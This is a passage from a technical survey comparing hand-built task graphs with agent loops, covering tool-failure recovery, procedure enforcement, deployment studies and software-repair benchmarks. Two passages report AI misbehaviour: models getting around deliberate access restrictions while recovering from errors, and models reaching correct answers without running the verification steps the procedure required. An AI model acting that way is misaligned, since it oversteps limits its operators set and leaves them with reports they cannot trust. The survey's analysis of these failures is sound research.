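| ALFWorld | 33.8 | 52.2 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| TextCraft-3 | 82.5 | 17.9 | 61.0 | 50.4 | 71.5 |
| Finance-Agent | 12.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

Both cyclic graphs did best on ALFWorld, where the agent can't see the whole house and so often has to resume a search that seemed finished. In TextCraft, the agent can check what it has and mostly needs to make the ingredients in the right order. The plain loop did best there, and choosing between subtasks mainly gave the weak model more chances to make mistakes.

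Local retries more than tripled the forward-only graph's success rate on TextCraft-3 but lowered it by about eight points on ALFWorld. Gharzeddine and Saab conclude that local retry can close part of the gap between forward-only and cyclic graphs, which is true of TextCraft but not of ALFWorld. One possible reason for the drop is that searching the same room again uses up actions that the agent needed elsewhere. On ALFWorld, the cyclic graphs beat the better of the two forward-only graphs by about five or six points. Some of that lead may not come from the ability to go back, because the forward-only router could give up, whereas the cyclic graphs kept running until the game reported success or the tool calls ran out.

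The cyclic graphs also used a lot of tokens. On ALFWorld tasks that both the loop and the task-specific cyclic graph solved, the graph averaged about 177,000 tokens and the loop about 45,000.

On Finance-Agent, the four main designs each succeeded in 11 to 16 of 105 attempts, too close to rank them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the research, with gpt-4o-mini still writing the graph and choosing the route, the generic cyclic graph succeeded in 12 of 70 attempts and the loop in 16. This benchmark is the most similar to the insect report, and no arrangement of steps made up for poor evidence, because searching again helps only if it finds something better.

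Another limit is that an edge out of a node doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake in the next node. In one failed ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean egg in a microwave, but it kept taking the egg out of the fridge and putting it back. The router identified the agent as "stuck in a loop" and moved the run to another subtask, where the agent did the same thing again. The run used all 75 of its tool calls.

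In a further set of runs, where the model that wrote the graphs also saw summaries of earlier successes, the generic cyclic graph solved 69.5% of TextCraft-3 tasks with gpt-4o-mini in every role. Using gpt-5-mini only to write the graph left the score about the same, at 68.7%. Using it only as the router raised the score to 91.1%, and using it only inside the nodes raised it to 95.5%. With gpt-5-mini in both of those roles, the graph solved every task. Much of the drop in score from free movement in the main table therefore comes from a weak model choosing badly.

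The researchers also misdirected runs on purpose. At the end of each subtask, the program had a 50% chance of ignoring the router's choice and sending the run to a different subtask at random. All the models were again gpt-4o-mini.

| Share of normal success rate kept | Cyclic, one per task | Cyclic, generic |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-2 | 59% | 96% |
| TextCraft-3 | 34% | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 87% | 77% |

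Misdirection barely affected the generic graph in TextCraft. Gharzeddine and Saab suggest that its conditions were simpler and less tied to the wording of one task, so a run could get back on course from almost anywhere. Another possible explanation on TextCraft-2 is that successful runs with the generic graph normally visited only 1.3 subtasks on average, compared with 2.5 for the task-specific graph, so the program had fewer chances to misdirect them. This can't explain much of the difference on TextCraft-3, where the averages were 4.6 and 5.7. The test left out the loop and the forward-only graph, so it doesn't establish that cyclic graphs recover from bad routing better than other designs.

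### Tool failures and newer models

Tools can also fail when the route is correct. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools of a standard benchmark at chosen points in each run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some of their apparent detections of wrong values were probably luck.

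The agents recovered fairly well from most faults. Without a fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered that rate to 39.9%, but timeouts, changed data formats and corrupted values had no clear effect. In up to 22.2% of trials, agents responded to a fault by calling the same tool at least three times in a row, though they rarely repeated an identical request. A limit on calls to the same tool would therefore catch these repeats more reliably than a check for identical requests.

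A graph is not automatically better than a loop at catching plausible wrong values. Suppose a database returns an insect count from 2008 under the heading 2018. `extract` copies the number, `verify` finds it in the source, and the run continues. To catch the error, the developer would have to think beforehand of adding a node that compares the figure with a second source. A model in a loop might notice that the number looks odd, but Kraishan's results suggest that it can't be relied on to do so.

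An agent loop relies on the model to decide how to recover from an error, so it can't recover this way when the model call itself fails. Even the most open-ended agent therefore needs some ordinary code that retries the call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a benchmark that injects faults into the connection between the program and the model. These faults lowered success on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. In October 2026, the same paper surveyed software that runs models or passes requests to them and found none that rewrites or annotates failed tool results, which leaves that job to whoever builds the harness.

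Another option is to put recovery advice in the prompt. Gupta (2026) tested this in *AgentFaultBench* by injecting tool errors while agents built with LangGraph and CrewAI worked on tasks in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing code. The prompt supplied the exact text the agents had to write, so the tasks tested only execution and recovery. Compared with a neutral reminder, the first version of the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons. The last two are inconclusive because some results are missing.

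A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude already completed the recoverable cases, so the advice could help them little. On six related tasks where Gupta hadn't previously tried the revised advice, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs with guidance and 142 with neutral feedback. These results are fairly good evidence that strong models need less help with visible tool errors. The evidence doesn't extend to research, where no prompt can specify what the finished report should contain.

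*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that telling a model to reflect on its mistakes was not enough to make recovery reliable. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which Reflexion, a method where the model criticizes its own failed attempts, held up worse than plain ReAct under a combination of faults.

A capable model may also go too far in recovering from errors. Some error messages mark limits that the developer or a website's owner set on purpose, and a model that treats them as obstacles may find a way around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this, with minimal real-world impact, including some where it reached data behind an access restriction.

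### Limits on repair

Wei wants to stop the model doing the work from choosing how to repair errors. In Wei's design, a planner produces a graph, a separate program runs it unchanged, and a third component handles failures in a fixed order.

| Level | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Network fault or timeout | Run the same node again |
| Local repair | Output fails its check, or a login fails | Change that node's settings |
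| New plan | The graph lacks a necessary step or dependency | Write a new version of the whole graph |

The program records how far each failed node has got. It refuses to change a node's settings before a retry, and refuses to ask for a new plan until it has tried a local repair on every failed node. A model can help diagnose the fault, but it can't skip a level. Each node also has a time limit $\tau_v$ and a maximum number of retries $b_v$. Leaving aside time spent waiting for people, one version of the graph therefore spends at most this long running its nodes:

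$$\sum_v \tau_v\,(b_v+1)$$

For example, a search with a 20-second limit and two retries takes at most a minute. The formula covers a single version of the plan, so the whole run has a limit only if the number of new plans is also limited.

The strict order delays recovery when the planner has left out a necessary step, because the program has to go through a retry and a local repair before it can correct the plan. The compulsory retry is also dangerous when the action is a payment. Wei allows fewer retries for such nodes, but the rule as written still requires one before a local repair. A developer would need to exempt actions that the program can't safely repeat.

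Wei also hides the history of failures from the nodes. Only the planner and the recovery component have access to it, and it can reach a node only as part of a new plan. This should make models less likely to repeat errors that they see in their context. But when a node runs again after a bad query, it has no information about what was wrong with the query, and the agent in the database example needed that information.

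Wei has not tested the proposal, but outlines an experiment that would compare seven designs on 50 tasks and measure the benefits of local repair and of new plans separately. The supporting evidence comes from an inspection of 70 open-source projects. Endless or unlimited cycles of failed recovery appeared in three of the four projects built around graphs and in none of the seven built around state machines. These numbers are small, and Wei calls the classification subjective and says other reviewers might disagree. If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that a graph alone prevents endless or unlimited repairs.

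In the insect graph, the escalation might never begin, because it starts when a node fails and the change of traps in 2009 doesn't make any node fail. Wei intends the design for engineering tasks whose dependencies a planner can write down before the run. For a task such as "Research this topic and write a survey", Wei says an agent loop or a graph that can change during the run would be more suitable.

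## What a fixed graph leaves out, and how much freedom deployed systems allow

A hand-built graph reliably handles only the cases its developer planned for. Whether it does better than an agent loop on the same work depends largely on its coverage, the share of cases that fit the graph.

### How much a graph has to cover

Suppose a company handles refund requests. A share $q$ of them fits its graph, which gets those right with probability $g$. On the rest the graph succeeds with probability $u$, mostly by luck. An agent loop succeeds with probability $a$ on any request. The graph does better overall when

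$$qg + (1-q)u > a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{a-u}{g-u}$$

With $g = 0.95$, $u = 0.10$ and $a = 0.80$, the graph needs a coverage of 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, to match the loop. It beats the loop by 15 points on requests that fit, but does worse overall if more than about 18% of requests don't fit. At a coverage of $q = 0.7$, it succeeds 69.5% of the time, compared with the loop's 80%.

The developer can add an exit, an edge that sends requests out of the graph to an agent loop. If the exit catches 90% of the uncovered requests, and the loop does as well on them as on any others, the combined system succeeds with probability

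$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.10) = 0.884$$

With these numbers, the combination beats both the graph and the loop alone, and it would still match the loop if the exit caught only half of the uncovered requests.

The exit should also be quite easy to trigger. Keeping a request that doesn't fit the graph lowers expected success by $a - u = 0.70$, while sending one that does fit to the loop lowers it by only $g - a = 0.15$. If $p$ is the chance that a request doesn't fit, the program should send it to the loop whenever $0.70p > 0.15(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 0.18, so even a request with an 80% chance of fitting should go to the loop.

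The assumption that the loop does equally well on requests outside the graph is weak, because those requests are often unusual. If the loop still succeeds on 80% of all requests but on only 50% of those outside the graph, the combined system succeeds on 80.3%, which is almost no better than the loop alone. A developer who plans to rely on an exit from the graph should test the loop separately on requests the graph doesn't cover.

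An exit also works only if the system can tell when to take it. A refund request for something the company never sold is easy to recognize, but in the insect example the system gets no sign that the traps have changed.

### How branches multiply

The other remedy is to add branches. A refund might depend on whether the item arrived damaged, whether the customer paid with a gift card and whether the parcel crossed a border. Three independent yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million.

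The graph doesn't have to grow that fast. If each condition affects only one step, the developer can put ten routers in a row, each with a short detour that rejoins the main path. There are still 1,024 routes through the graph, and tests can easily miss a fault that occurs only when two particular conditions are both present. If the conditions interact, so that a damaged gift-card purchase from abroad has its own rules, the graph grows because it needs separate branches.

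Rare exceptions can also add up to a large share of requests. If twenty independent exceptions each affect 2% of requests, only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of requests have none of them. To cover more than 82% of requests, the developer has to write branches for eleven of the twenty. In practice some exceptions are much rarer than others, so the last few branches cover almost no additional requests, though they take as much work as the first few.

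Real procedures can branch heavily. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can use simulated tools to carry out expert-written standard operating procedures, the instructions that companies give their staff for routine work. The harder of its two procedures for detecting abuse of referral bonuses has 28 steps and 12 decision points. If each decision point had two independent outcomes, there would be 4,096 routes, and the benchmark has 200 cases to test them. The routes converge on seven possible penalties.

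Models working in loops with the whole procedure in their prompt still got 84% of these cases right on average. They got only 28% right on a video annotation procedure, which has two decision points but is much longer and comes with 26 tools, 20 of them irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 20.8% to 37%. So the number of branches isn't a good guide to how hard a procedure is for a loop, and part of the benefit of a graph may come from giving each node a short list of tools.

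### When leaving the procedure is the error

Leaving the graph can rescue a case, as in the refund example, but in other work it is a failure even if the customer ends up happy. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan application, where the agent has to verify the applicant's identity, check their credit, and assess their finances and the risk before it decides. An agent that skips the risk assessment and approves the loan gives the applicant what they wanted but exposes the lender to financial and regulatory trouble. It would still pass a test that checks only whether the applicant got the loan.

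If the right response to an uncovered request is to refuse it or pass it to a person, a fixed node can do that, which raises $u$. With $u = 0.90$ instead of 0.10, the graph with 70% coverage succeeds 93.5% of the time and doesn't need a loop.

The customer-support system in *CRM-Agent-Bench* follows this design. On each turn, a classifier chooses one node for the user's request, and unsafe or out-of-scope requests get a fixed refusal. Within the support node, two gates check the request before the system opens a new support case. They reject unverified customers, unsupported credits and promises about legal matters, and a rejection leaves the business records unchanged. The benchmark grades the order of the tool calls as well as the actions, the reply and the final records, and a run must get all four right.

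*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues in general for putting such rules in code. A rule in a prompt only makes the right behavior more likely, because the model samples each decision. Each new rule also competes with the others for the model's attention, so a longer prompt may reduce compliance. Code that runs a check before every write has neither problem. The argument is correct that code can guarantee compliance in a way a prompt can't, but it doesn't establish how often a capable model breaks a rule in its prompt.

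### The same procedure in a prompt and in code

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) provides the best recent measurement, from tests of four open-weight models on 13 of the SOP-Bench procedures in July and August 2026. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and worked through it in a loop. In the other, a server released the same text one step at a time, and the model had to report each step's result before it saw the next.

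The researchers counted a run as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. The table leaves out the video annotation procedure, whose many branches make that measure unreliable.

| Model | Followed the procedure: prompt → steps | Correct and followed it: prompt → steps | Change in all correct answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
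| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

All four models followed the procedure more often when the server controlled the order, but the three larger ones gave fewer correct answers. Ministral's gain in the last column is within the margin of error. Most of its improvement in the middle column came from cases where it had previously answered correctly without doing the required work.

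Those shortcuts were common on one procedure, which checks whether a business is what it claims to be. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the verification tools. Delivering the procedure one step at a time reduced that share to between 0% and 8%. An ordinary accuracy score counts these runs as correct, though a bank's auditor would care that they skipped the verification tools.

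Calling half the expected tools is a lenient standard. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% under step-by-step delivery and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They don't trust the stricter figures either, because the benchmark has no independent list of the tools each case needs. The safest reading is that enforcement stopped the larger models from skipping most of a procedure, but it is unknown whether it made them complete all of it. Enforcement also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

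The losses were largest on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, the share of runs that were correct and followed the procedure fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on the harder referral procedure. The server releases steps in a set order, which in effect makes the procedure a fixed chain. Any branching stays inside the text of a step, and the model has to interpret it without seeing later steps. A task graph with routers in code might do better on the same procedures, but Schabert and Peters leave that for future work.

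Enforcing a procedure also repeats its mistakes in every run. In early trials, the customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved, and step-by-step delivery scored 14 points lower than giving the model the whole prompt. The researchers found the fault using the records of each step, and changing the order cut the gap to 4 points. They excluded a fourteenth procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, because a bug in its barcode tool meant that following the procedure faithfully gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. Models given the whole prompt had scored higher on it by avoiding the tools.

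A side experiment with DeepSeek V3.2 suggests that a lot of the benefit comes from writing the procedure down properly. With the original prose, 60.8% of answers were correct. A rewritten version that specified the tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle edge cases raised that to 82.6%, still as a single prompt. Giving the model the rewritten text one step at a time lowered accuracy to 78.0%. Developers have to do this rewriting to draw a graph, so comparing a careful graph with a vague prompt mixes the effect of the graph with the effect of better instructions. The rewriting also encouraged shortcuts, which rose from 0.3% of correct answers with the original prose to 5.1% with the rewritten prompt.

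### Code that chooses the branch

Balaji and colleagues tested the design that Schabert and Peters left out. Their benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. The other was a state machine that gave the model only the current node's instructions and tools. After each tool call, code evaluated the conditions and chose the next node.

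A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unneeded or out of order. Otherwise, it scored the share of inputs to those calls that were correct. These are GPT-4o's average scores:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | Code chooses the next node |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer doesn't supply a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

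When everything worked, using the state machine instead of the long prompt made no difference. When a result or detail was missing, the agent should have skipped the steps that depended on it, but with the long prompt it often went ahead anyway. The state machine did better almost entirely because it didn't move past an unmet condition. This advantage was enough for GPT-4o mini in the state machine to outscore GPT-4o with the long prompt, 0.649 to 0.564, averaged over the three domains.

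The comparison uses models from 2024 and favors the state machine in a few ways. The graph that guides the state machine also defines the correct answers, so the graph's coverage is 100%. Changing nodes also changes the prompt and the tools, so the results can't separate the effect of enforced order from that of shorter instructions. The researchers left out ReAct-style loops, which they considered too slow for live conversations. They work for Observe.AI, which runs the state-machine design for clients on more than 6,000 calls a day.

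Their account of building the benchmark gives some idea of how hard it is to write a correct graph. A model drafted ten graphs in under an hour. Five contact-center workers then checked whether each was logical, coherent and suitably complex, and only four of the ten satisfied all five reviewers.

The two studies suggest enforcing the conditions that must hold before an action and letting the model interpret the rest. Several systems from 2026 do something like this. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a second model that tracks the conversation on a graph. On every turn, this second model lists the customer's open requests, goes through the nodes for each one, cites evidence that each condition holds and stops at the first that doesn't. Code stores the result, and the agent gets the exact next action.

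In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) translate a company manual into a formal shield that takes the history of the run into account. The shield blocks bad tool calls and guides the agent toward permitted progress. They report that small open models with the shield complied better than proprietary models without it. *COVENANT* (2026) treats a written procedure as source code and compiles it into a control-flow graph. A controller then follows the graph and checks each step.

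It is hard to measure the newest models on this kind of work. The best-known family of tests is tau-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, uses a company's tools and must follow its policies. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, removed the results of one agent design because its worked examples included cases from the test. They have since paused updates for new models. A related Princeton page, *Benchmark*, describes a cleaned version of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the original tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible. An agent that correctly refused to book such a flight could have lost points.

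Language models still fail often on recent tests that include policies. *SOP-Maze* (2026) found that nearly all leading models struggled with complicated business procedures, and one of the three main kinds of error was "route blindness", or difficulty following the procedure. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for agents working in simulated business systems with 512 tools, graded on policy compliance and unintended side effects as well as the goal. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. Nobody ran a hand-built graph on the same tasks, so these scores don't show how many of the failures a graph would have prevented. A graph would probably cover only a small share of the tasks, since they involve 512 tools and eight business areas.

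### What companies deploy

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 systems used structured workflows in which developers had defined the sequence of tasks.

One deployed system helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Some other systems had more than 20 subtasks, and the developer specified what to look up in each. Only one of the 20 systems explored without such constraints. It ran in an isolated sandbox, and automated tests checked its work.

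In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five, based on 60 responses. The 68% figure is better evidence about supervision than about who chooses the next step, though Pan and colleagues treat it as further evidence of static workflows. An agent loop that stops after eight turns to ask its user a question falls within the 68%, while a fixed pipeline of 30 nodes with no human approval doesn't.

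The developers used structure mainly to make their systems reliable. They wanted to control what the system did and give an expert a place to check it. Many were also automating a process their company already had, so the sequence of steps was already set. They limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, model-made plans were unpredictable and extra steps took time.

Many of these constraints seem to exist because results are hard to check. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark for their system. A coding agent gets quick feedback from a compiler or test suite, but the insurance system gets it much later, through delayed approvals and financial losses. When a team can't quickly tell whether a run went well, it makes sense to keep runs similar. The one unconstrained system fits this explanation, since it had both a sandbox and automated tests.

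Teams also limited damage in ways other than fixing the steps. Six gave their agents read-only access. Such an agent might, for example, diagnose a server fault and propose a repair for an engineer to carry out. Other teams ran the agent in a copy of the real environment or put a restricted layer between it and the company's tools. These limits work equally well around an agent loop, so a developer who worries mainly about harmful actions may not need a task graph.

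The sample has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They started the interviews with teams from their own professional network and expanded from there, mostly in the Americas. They recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Even if the sample had been random, finding 16 structured systems out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 58% to 92%. The study also covers only systems that reached a pilot or production, so it can't compare them with projects that failed or show that structure is why they succeeded.

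The findings also reflect 2025, when the interviewed teams mentioned models like Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Some of the structure may have compensated for weaknesses that later models don't have, although an insurer would still need a predictable sequence even with a better model.

### Templates and open-source projects

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* examined 6,003 public templates for n8n. Only 23% are simple chains, while 22% branch and merge and 19% contain cycles. Many of the nodes are agents with tools, so a workflow drawn as a graph may contain several agent loops. Because n8n's visual editor produces only graphs, the study can't show whether people prefer graphs to agent loops.

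The study also found that in 42% of templates, the model's output passes through some logic, such as a condition or a parser, before it reaches an outside service like email or a database. In 27%, the output reaches the service without any intermediate step that the researchers could detect. Only 2.8% include a human approval step before the output reaches the service.

That looks like the opposite of the production survey, where people supervise nearly everything. Some of the difference comes from the study's method, which detects only explicit approval nodes or phrases. It misses a person who reads a draft in their inbox before sending it, and one of the study's own examples saves replies to Gmail as drafts. Templates are also often demonstrations and may leave out safeguards that a company would add. On the other hand, the study labels a template as human-gated if even one path has an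 approval, so some of the 2.8% have other paths with none.

Wei, whose design for escalating repairs assumes a fixed graph, found that agent loops were the most common design among open-source projects, with 42 of 70. One appendix heading gives the count as 41, but the list beneath it has 50 projects. Removing the eight that also appear in another category leaves 42. Wei calls the selection subjective and says reclassifying the borderline projects could change each category's share by up to ten percentage points.

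| Source | What it counted | Where the examples came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Systems in production or pilots | Professional contacts and further recruitment | 16 of 20 use structured workflows |
| *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* | Public templates | The n8n template library | All are graphs, and 23% are simple chains |
| Wei | Open-source projects | GitHub searches, curated lists and citations | 42 of 70 are agent loops |

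The most important difference is probably how many requests a single graph could cover. Wei's list includes many general coding assistants, such as Cline, Gemini CLI and Goose. Their developers don't know whether the next user will want a bug fixed or a program translated into another language, so any graph of the task would fit only a small share of requests. Coding agents also get quick feedback. The team automating insurance approvals constantly repeats a task it knows in advance, and it gets slow feedback. Both groups could be making the right choice.

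Differing definitions also account for some of the gap. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Zafin, a banking software company. Its outer workflow fixes the order of steps and the position of each gate, while an agent chooses its own approach within a step. Pan and colleagues would presumably count it as a structured workflow, whereas Wei classifies most mixed systems by the part that executes the work, which here is an agent loop.

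None of the three studies weights its examples by use, so a coding assistant that handles a million tasks a day counts as one project, and a template that nobody has run counts as one template.

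## Software repair: from fixed pipelines to agent loops

Software repair is the best-documented case of developers moving from hand-built graphs to agent loops. In 2024, a fixed pipeline repaired more bugs than any open-source agent on a standard test. By September 2026, a loop with a single tool solved 97% of the problems in a closely related test. Both the models and the test had changed, so the scores alone can't show how much the new design contributed.

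### The task

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, a system receives the written report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs tests that the system hasn't seen.

Researchers mostly use two subsets of SWE-bench, which describes Lite as 300 problems chosen to make evaluation cheaper and Verified as 500 problems filtered by people. Annotators checked that each Verified problem had a clear description and correct tests and could be solved. Lite is less clean. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified all 300 Lite issues by hand and found that 10.0% lacked necessary information, 5.0% proposed a misleading solution and 4.3% contained the exact fix. Scores on the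 two subsets are therefore not interchangeable.

### Agentless, step by step

Xia and colleagues built Agentless to test whether software repair needs agents. A program takes every issue through the same steps and prompts GPT-4o with a narrow question at each step.

The program starts by finding where to edit, in three steps. First, it shows the model a tree of the project's file names and asks for the most suspicious files. It also has the model rule out irrelevant folders, then searches the rest for code that resembles the issue text. It keeps the three files that rank best overall. Second, it shows the model only the class and function headers in those files and asks which ones matter. Third, it shows the model the full code of those parts and asks four times for exact places to edit, which gives four sets of places.

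| Step | Average lines of code kept | Issues where the kept code includes the place the developers edited |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 3,424 | 81.7% |
| Classes and functions | 698 | 58.3% |
| Exact places, in each of the four sets | 165 to 213 | 48.3% to 49.7% |

The steps exclude about 95% of the code, but in roughly half of the issues they also exclude the right place to make the fix. A bug can sometimes be fixed correctly elsewhere, but otherwise the pipeline cannot recover, because it has no edge from repair back to search.

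The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets, or 40 per issue. Each patch consists of a piece of existing code and its replacement, which is shorter than rewriting the file and leaves less room for mistakes. The system fixed 96 issues when the four sets were kept separate, compared with 85 when the researchers merged them into one longer context.

The program must then choose among the 40 patches. The project's existing tests can show that a patch breaks something, but none reproduces the reported bug, so the model writes 40 candidate tests that should print one message if the bug is present and another if it is gone. The program runs these tests on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't reproduce the bug, and keeps the most common version of the rest.

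The program first selects the patches that break the fewest existing tests, not counting tests that the model expects a correct fix to change. Of these, it keeps the patches that pass the new test, or ignores that test if every patch fails it. It then strips out superficial differences such as spacing and comments, and submits the patch that occurs most often.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 Lite issues (32.00%) at an average cost of $0.70 each. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time, although several commercial systems did better, the best of them fixing 43.0%. OpenAI used the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

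The selection steps contributed a good deal of this. Voting alone fixed 77 issues, adding the existing tests raised that to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96. Yet the new tests were poor. The program obtained one for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' own fix. The fallback to existing tests probably limited the harm from bad tests. Perfect selection from the same patches would have fixed 126 issues.

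### The case against agents in 2024

Xia and colleagues gave three reasons for not letting the model choose its own steps:

- **Tools are hard to design and use.** An agent acts through an interface that somebody has to specify carefully, and a badly specified or badly used tool wastes calls and lowers performance.
- **Nobody controls the plan.** An agent may take 30 or 40 turns with few checks on whether each action makes sense. It can easily get lost, and a developer then struggles to find the turn where it went wrong.
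- **Models are bad at reflecting on their own work.** They tend to accept misleading information, so one wrong step can distort everything after it.

The paper attributes all three reasons to the gap between people and the language models of the day. These reasons favored a pipeline in 2024, but a more capable model could weaken each of them.

Even in 2024, Agentless's advantage depended on which agent it was compared with. With GPT-4o as the model for every system, Agentless fixed 96 Lite issues, while the agent loop SWE-agent fixed only 55, at $2.53 each. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that lets the model search the code repeatedly, fixed 92, and the commercial MentatBot fixed 114. Closed-source agents also did better than Agentless on issues with no clue about where the bug was, where a fixed procedure for finding the right file is most likely to fail. Xia and colleagues attribute the agents'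 better results on these issues to their search tools.

### A loop of about a hundred lines

In July 2025 the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, a plain agent loop in which the model's only tool is a command shell. The class that implements the agent's control flow is about 100 lines of Python, but a run needs other code too. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines.

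With Claude Sonnet 4, this loop solved 65% of Verified. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with a more elaborate harness that it never published. In its SWE-agent launch post, the team explains the result by saying that earlier models were good at little besides conversation, but by 2025 companies were training models specifically to code as agents. The team adds in the current SWE-agent documentation that it heavily emphasized special tools and interfaces in 2024, and that much of this is no longer necessary. With Gemini 3 Pro, the loop reached 74%, according to the SWE-agent package notes.

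With the best models, the loop now solves nearly all of the benchmark's problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 88 results, almost all from mini-SWE-agent. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4%, costing ten cents a problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The weakest model in the same loop, Command A, scored 7.8%. Almost all of the difference in scores must come from the models, since the loop and the problems were the same. Vals AI no longer tests new models on Verified because the scores have saturated.

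More elaborate agents didn't do better in the few cases where Vals AI ran the same model in another harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal loop and 85.8% in Anthropic's product Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal loop, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in Factory, another product. The products cost less per problem, about two thirds less for Claude Code, so they may have done less work. They are also agent loops, so this compares tools and settings more than control flow.

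The rise from 32% to 97% is hard to interpret for several reasons. Agentless scored 38.8% on Verified with GPT-4o, so about 7 of the 33 points between its Lite score and the loop's 65% come from the change of test set. The issues and their fixes are public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent also aren't necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses formal tool requests.

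### The same model in both designs

Comparing systems that use the same model removes the largest of these problems. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two such comparisons, and Xia and colleagues' results provide an earlier one. All the scores are on Verified.

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 50.8% | 49.0% |
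| Kimi-Dev, 2025 | 60.4% | 48.6% |

The pipeline's lead over the loop shrank from 15.6 points with GPT-4o to 1.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the pipeline wrote 40 patches per issue with Claude and the loop had a single attempt. This is the clearest evidence that loops gained on pipelines for reasons other than a general rise in scores. The comparison isn't clean, because the loop changed along with the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the later loop, which scored 49%, as having only a shell and a tool for viewing and editing files, which is simpler than the SWE-agent of early 2024.

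Kimi-Dev's pipeline scored higher than its loop, contrary to the trend, but the two scores also come from different numbers of attempts. When the pipeline wrote one patch and one test instead of 40 of each, it scored 48.0%, practically the same as the loop. Its lead therefore came from generating many patches and testing them against each other, which a developer could also do with several runs of a loop. With a perfect judge to choose among the patches, ten runs of the loop would have solved 74.0% of the issues, and 30 attempts with the pipeline would have solved 73.8%.

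The more original part of the study is its training method. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5-72B and trained it on the stages of a pipeline like Agentless: finding the right file, editing the code and writing tests. Each stage produces one answer that a program can grade immediately. In reinforcement learning, for example, a patch received a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. A loop gives a much weaker training signal because a single pass or fail at the end covers dozens of turns. The researchers then used about 5,000 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to adapt the stage-trained model to a loop.

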